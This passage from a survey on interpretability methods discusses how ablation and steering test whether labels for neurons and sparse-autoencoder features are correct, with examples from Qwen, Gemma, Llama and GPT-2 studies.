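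Steering can avoid an error that occurs when the explainer describes a feature from its top images. If a feature detects branches, many of its top images may also contain birds, and the explainer may describe the birds instead. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. For InternVL3, descriptions from top images named an animal instead of the background in 19 cases when the inactive regions were hidden, and in 125 cases when a heatmap marked the active regions. Steering on a blank image never produced this error. These features were chosen for their large differences, so the error is probably less common overall.

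All of these measures test whether a description predicts the feature's activation on images. Although the intervention helps produce the description, they do not test whether the description predicts the feature's effect in ordinary use.

*LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in vision models, uses an image generator to remove the described concept from a picture. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the matching ResNet-50 neuron close to zero. This edit to the input gives causal evidence that the concept activates the neuron, but like the copy-paste examples, it does not isolate the neuron's effect on the output.

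### Labels that failed a causal test

Several studies from 2026 found units whose labels looked right until someone intervened. They used sparse-autoencoder features, mostly in full language models.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that the model is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Increasing the feature did not make the disclaimers more common. At a moderate strength, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. Someone who tested only one strength could have confirmed or rejected the label, depending on which strength they chose.

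Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of this change may be damage to the model. Steering a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a similar but cleaner switch, making the model write as a collective "we". A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, and the study does not show how common such features are.

A second experiment tested three Qwen features together. Subtracting any one feature's direction left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but subtracting all three replaced much of their content with placeholders. Subtracting three directions changes the model's state more than subtracting one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the result with random directions that distorted the state by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs when the three features were subtracted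 and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the damage depended on the directions and not only on the size of the change. However, subtracting a large vector removes more than a feature's normal contribution, so this is weaker evidence that the model needs the three features in ordinary use.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced basic examples of steering in the full Llama 3.1 8B model, but the results were sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context, and thematically similar features were hard to tell apart. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that steering can fail or have unintended effects on particular inputs, so a few successful examples do not establish that a label is correct.

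Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, mainly used a toy model whose correct directions are known. The model stored 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Bal matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction, then intervened on that feature. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. The matching used directions, not text descriptions, so these figures are not error rates for written labels.

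The toy model also shows how ablation and steering can disagree. As in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, it sometimes stores two concepts in opposite directions, d and −d. Suppose a feature has direction d and cannot be negative, so it is active on the first concept but always zero on the second. Bal's match ignores the sign, so the feature counts as a perfect match for both. Setting the feature to zero has no effect when the second concept is present, because it is already zero. But pushing the model's state towards −d makes the second concept appear in the output.

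Bal also tested 83 concepts on one published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a full language model. Only seven had a matching feature, and one of those seven features was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this problem is. In the same autoencoder, a few features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the nearest match is weak evidence for a label.

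### What ablation and steering establish

Ablation tests whether a model needs a unit's activation on the inputs tested, while steering tests whether changing the activation is enough to change the output in a given context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that both results can be over-interpreted. Even after a successful ablation, another unit might have the same effect on different inputs. Even after successful steering, the model might still produce the behaviour through a different mechanism, because steering bypasses the computation that normally activates the unit.

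The two tests can therefore give four combinations of results:

| Ablation changes the output | Steering changes the output | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit contributes on these inputs, and changing it alone can have an effect |
| Yes | No | The unit works only together with others, or the steering strength or context was unsuitable |
| No | Yes | Other units can replace it, or the model does not normally use it this way |
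| No | No | The tests found no role on these inputs |

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses steering rather than ablation because adding to one feature can have a visible effect even if other features carry the same content. However, steering can push the model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Ablation can do this too, though interchange interventions reduce the risk.

Sparse-autoencoder features need one more precaution. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's state imperfectly, so replacing the state with an edited reconstruction changes it in two ways: through the edit and through the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends keeping the error term. If h is the original state, D contains the features' directions, and z and z′ are their strengths before and after the edit, the new state is

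h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If nothing is edited, z′ equals z and the model's output stays the same. This problem does not arise for a neuron, because one can change its activation directly.

### Testing each concept separately

For a polysemantic neuron, both interventions can disturb several concepts at once. The neuron contributes its activation times the same vector v, whichever concept activated it. If a neuron responds to snow and to dogs, setting its activation to zero on a text about both removes both contributions, so any change in the output could come from either.

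Testing each concept on separate texts makes the result clearer. Suppose ablating the neuron changes the output by an average of 0.10 bits on texts about snow and has no effect on texts about dogs. A test set with 90 snow texts and 10 dog texts would give an average of 0.09 bits, which could seem to confirm the description "snow and dogs". With 10 snow texts and 90 dog texts, the average would be 0.01 bits, and the neuron could seem unimportant. Reporting the two groups separately shows that the output depends on the neuron in the snow texts but not in the dog texts tested. A third group of texts with neither concept would show whether the ablation causes more general damage.

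The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post about Gemma 2 2B, compares neuron activations across prompts with minimal differences before steering the neurons. This model's neurons are active on 10% to 25% of tokens, so prompts on different topics would differ in the activations of many neurons. The post reports large effects from small sets of neurons, including when compared with random ones, but its author is less confident that the results apply to other tasks and models.

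A steering test also needs separate contexts. On an open-ended prompt such as "I think", raising the snow-and-dog neuron's activation might produce only text about snow, because later layers need a signal from other neurons to produce words about dogs. Those words are more likely to appear on prompts where mentioning a dog would be natural. One can measure how steering changes the use of words about snow and words about dogs on both kinds of prompt, and compare these changes with those from steering a random neuron at equal strength.

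The activation set in a test should also match the concept. If the neuron's activation is usually between 8 and 10 on snow and between 3 and 5 on dogs, a test of its role for dogs should use values around 4, even if the effect is smaller and takes more prompts to detect. Fixing the activation at 10 would test a level that dogs rarely produce.

These tests may show that a neuron has the same effect for several input concepts. For example, the Llama neuron that promotes "John" would look polysemantic from a list of its inputs, although it makes the same name more likely in different contexts. Other neurons may have a different effect for each concept, because later layers combine v with different signals. To distinguish these cases, one has to record which tokens become more or less likely for each concept, since the size of the change would be the same for both.
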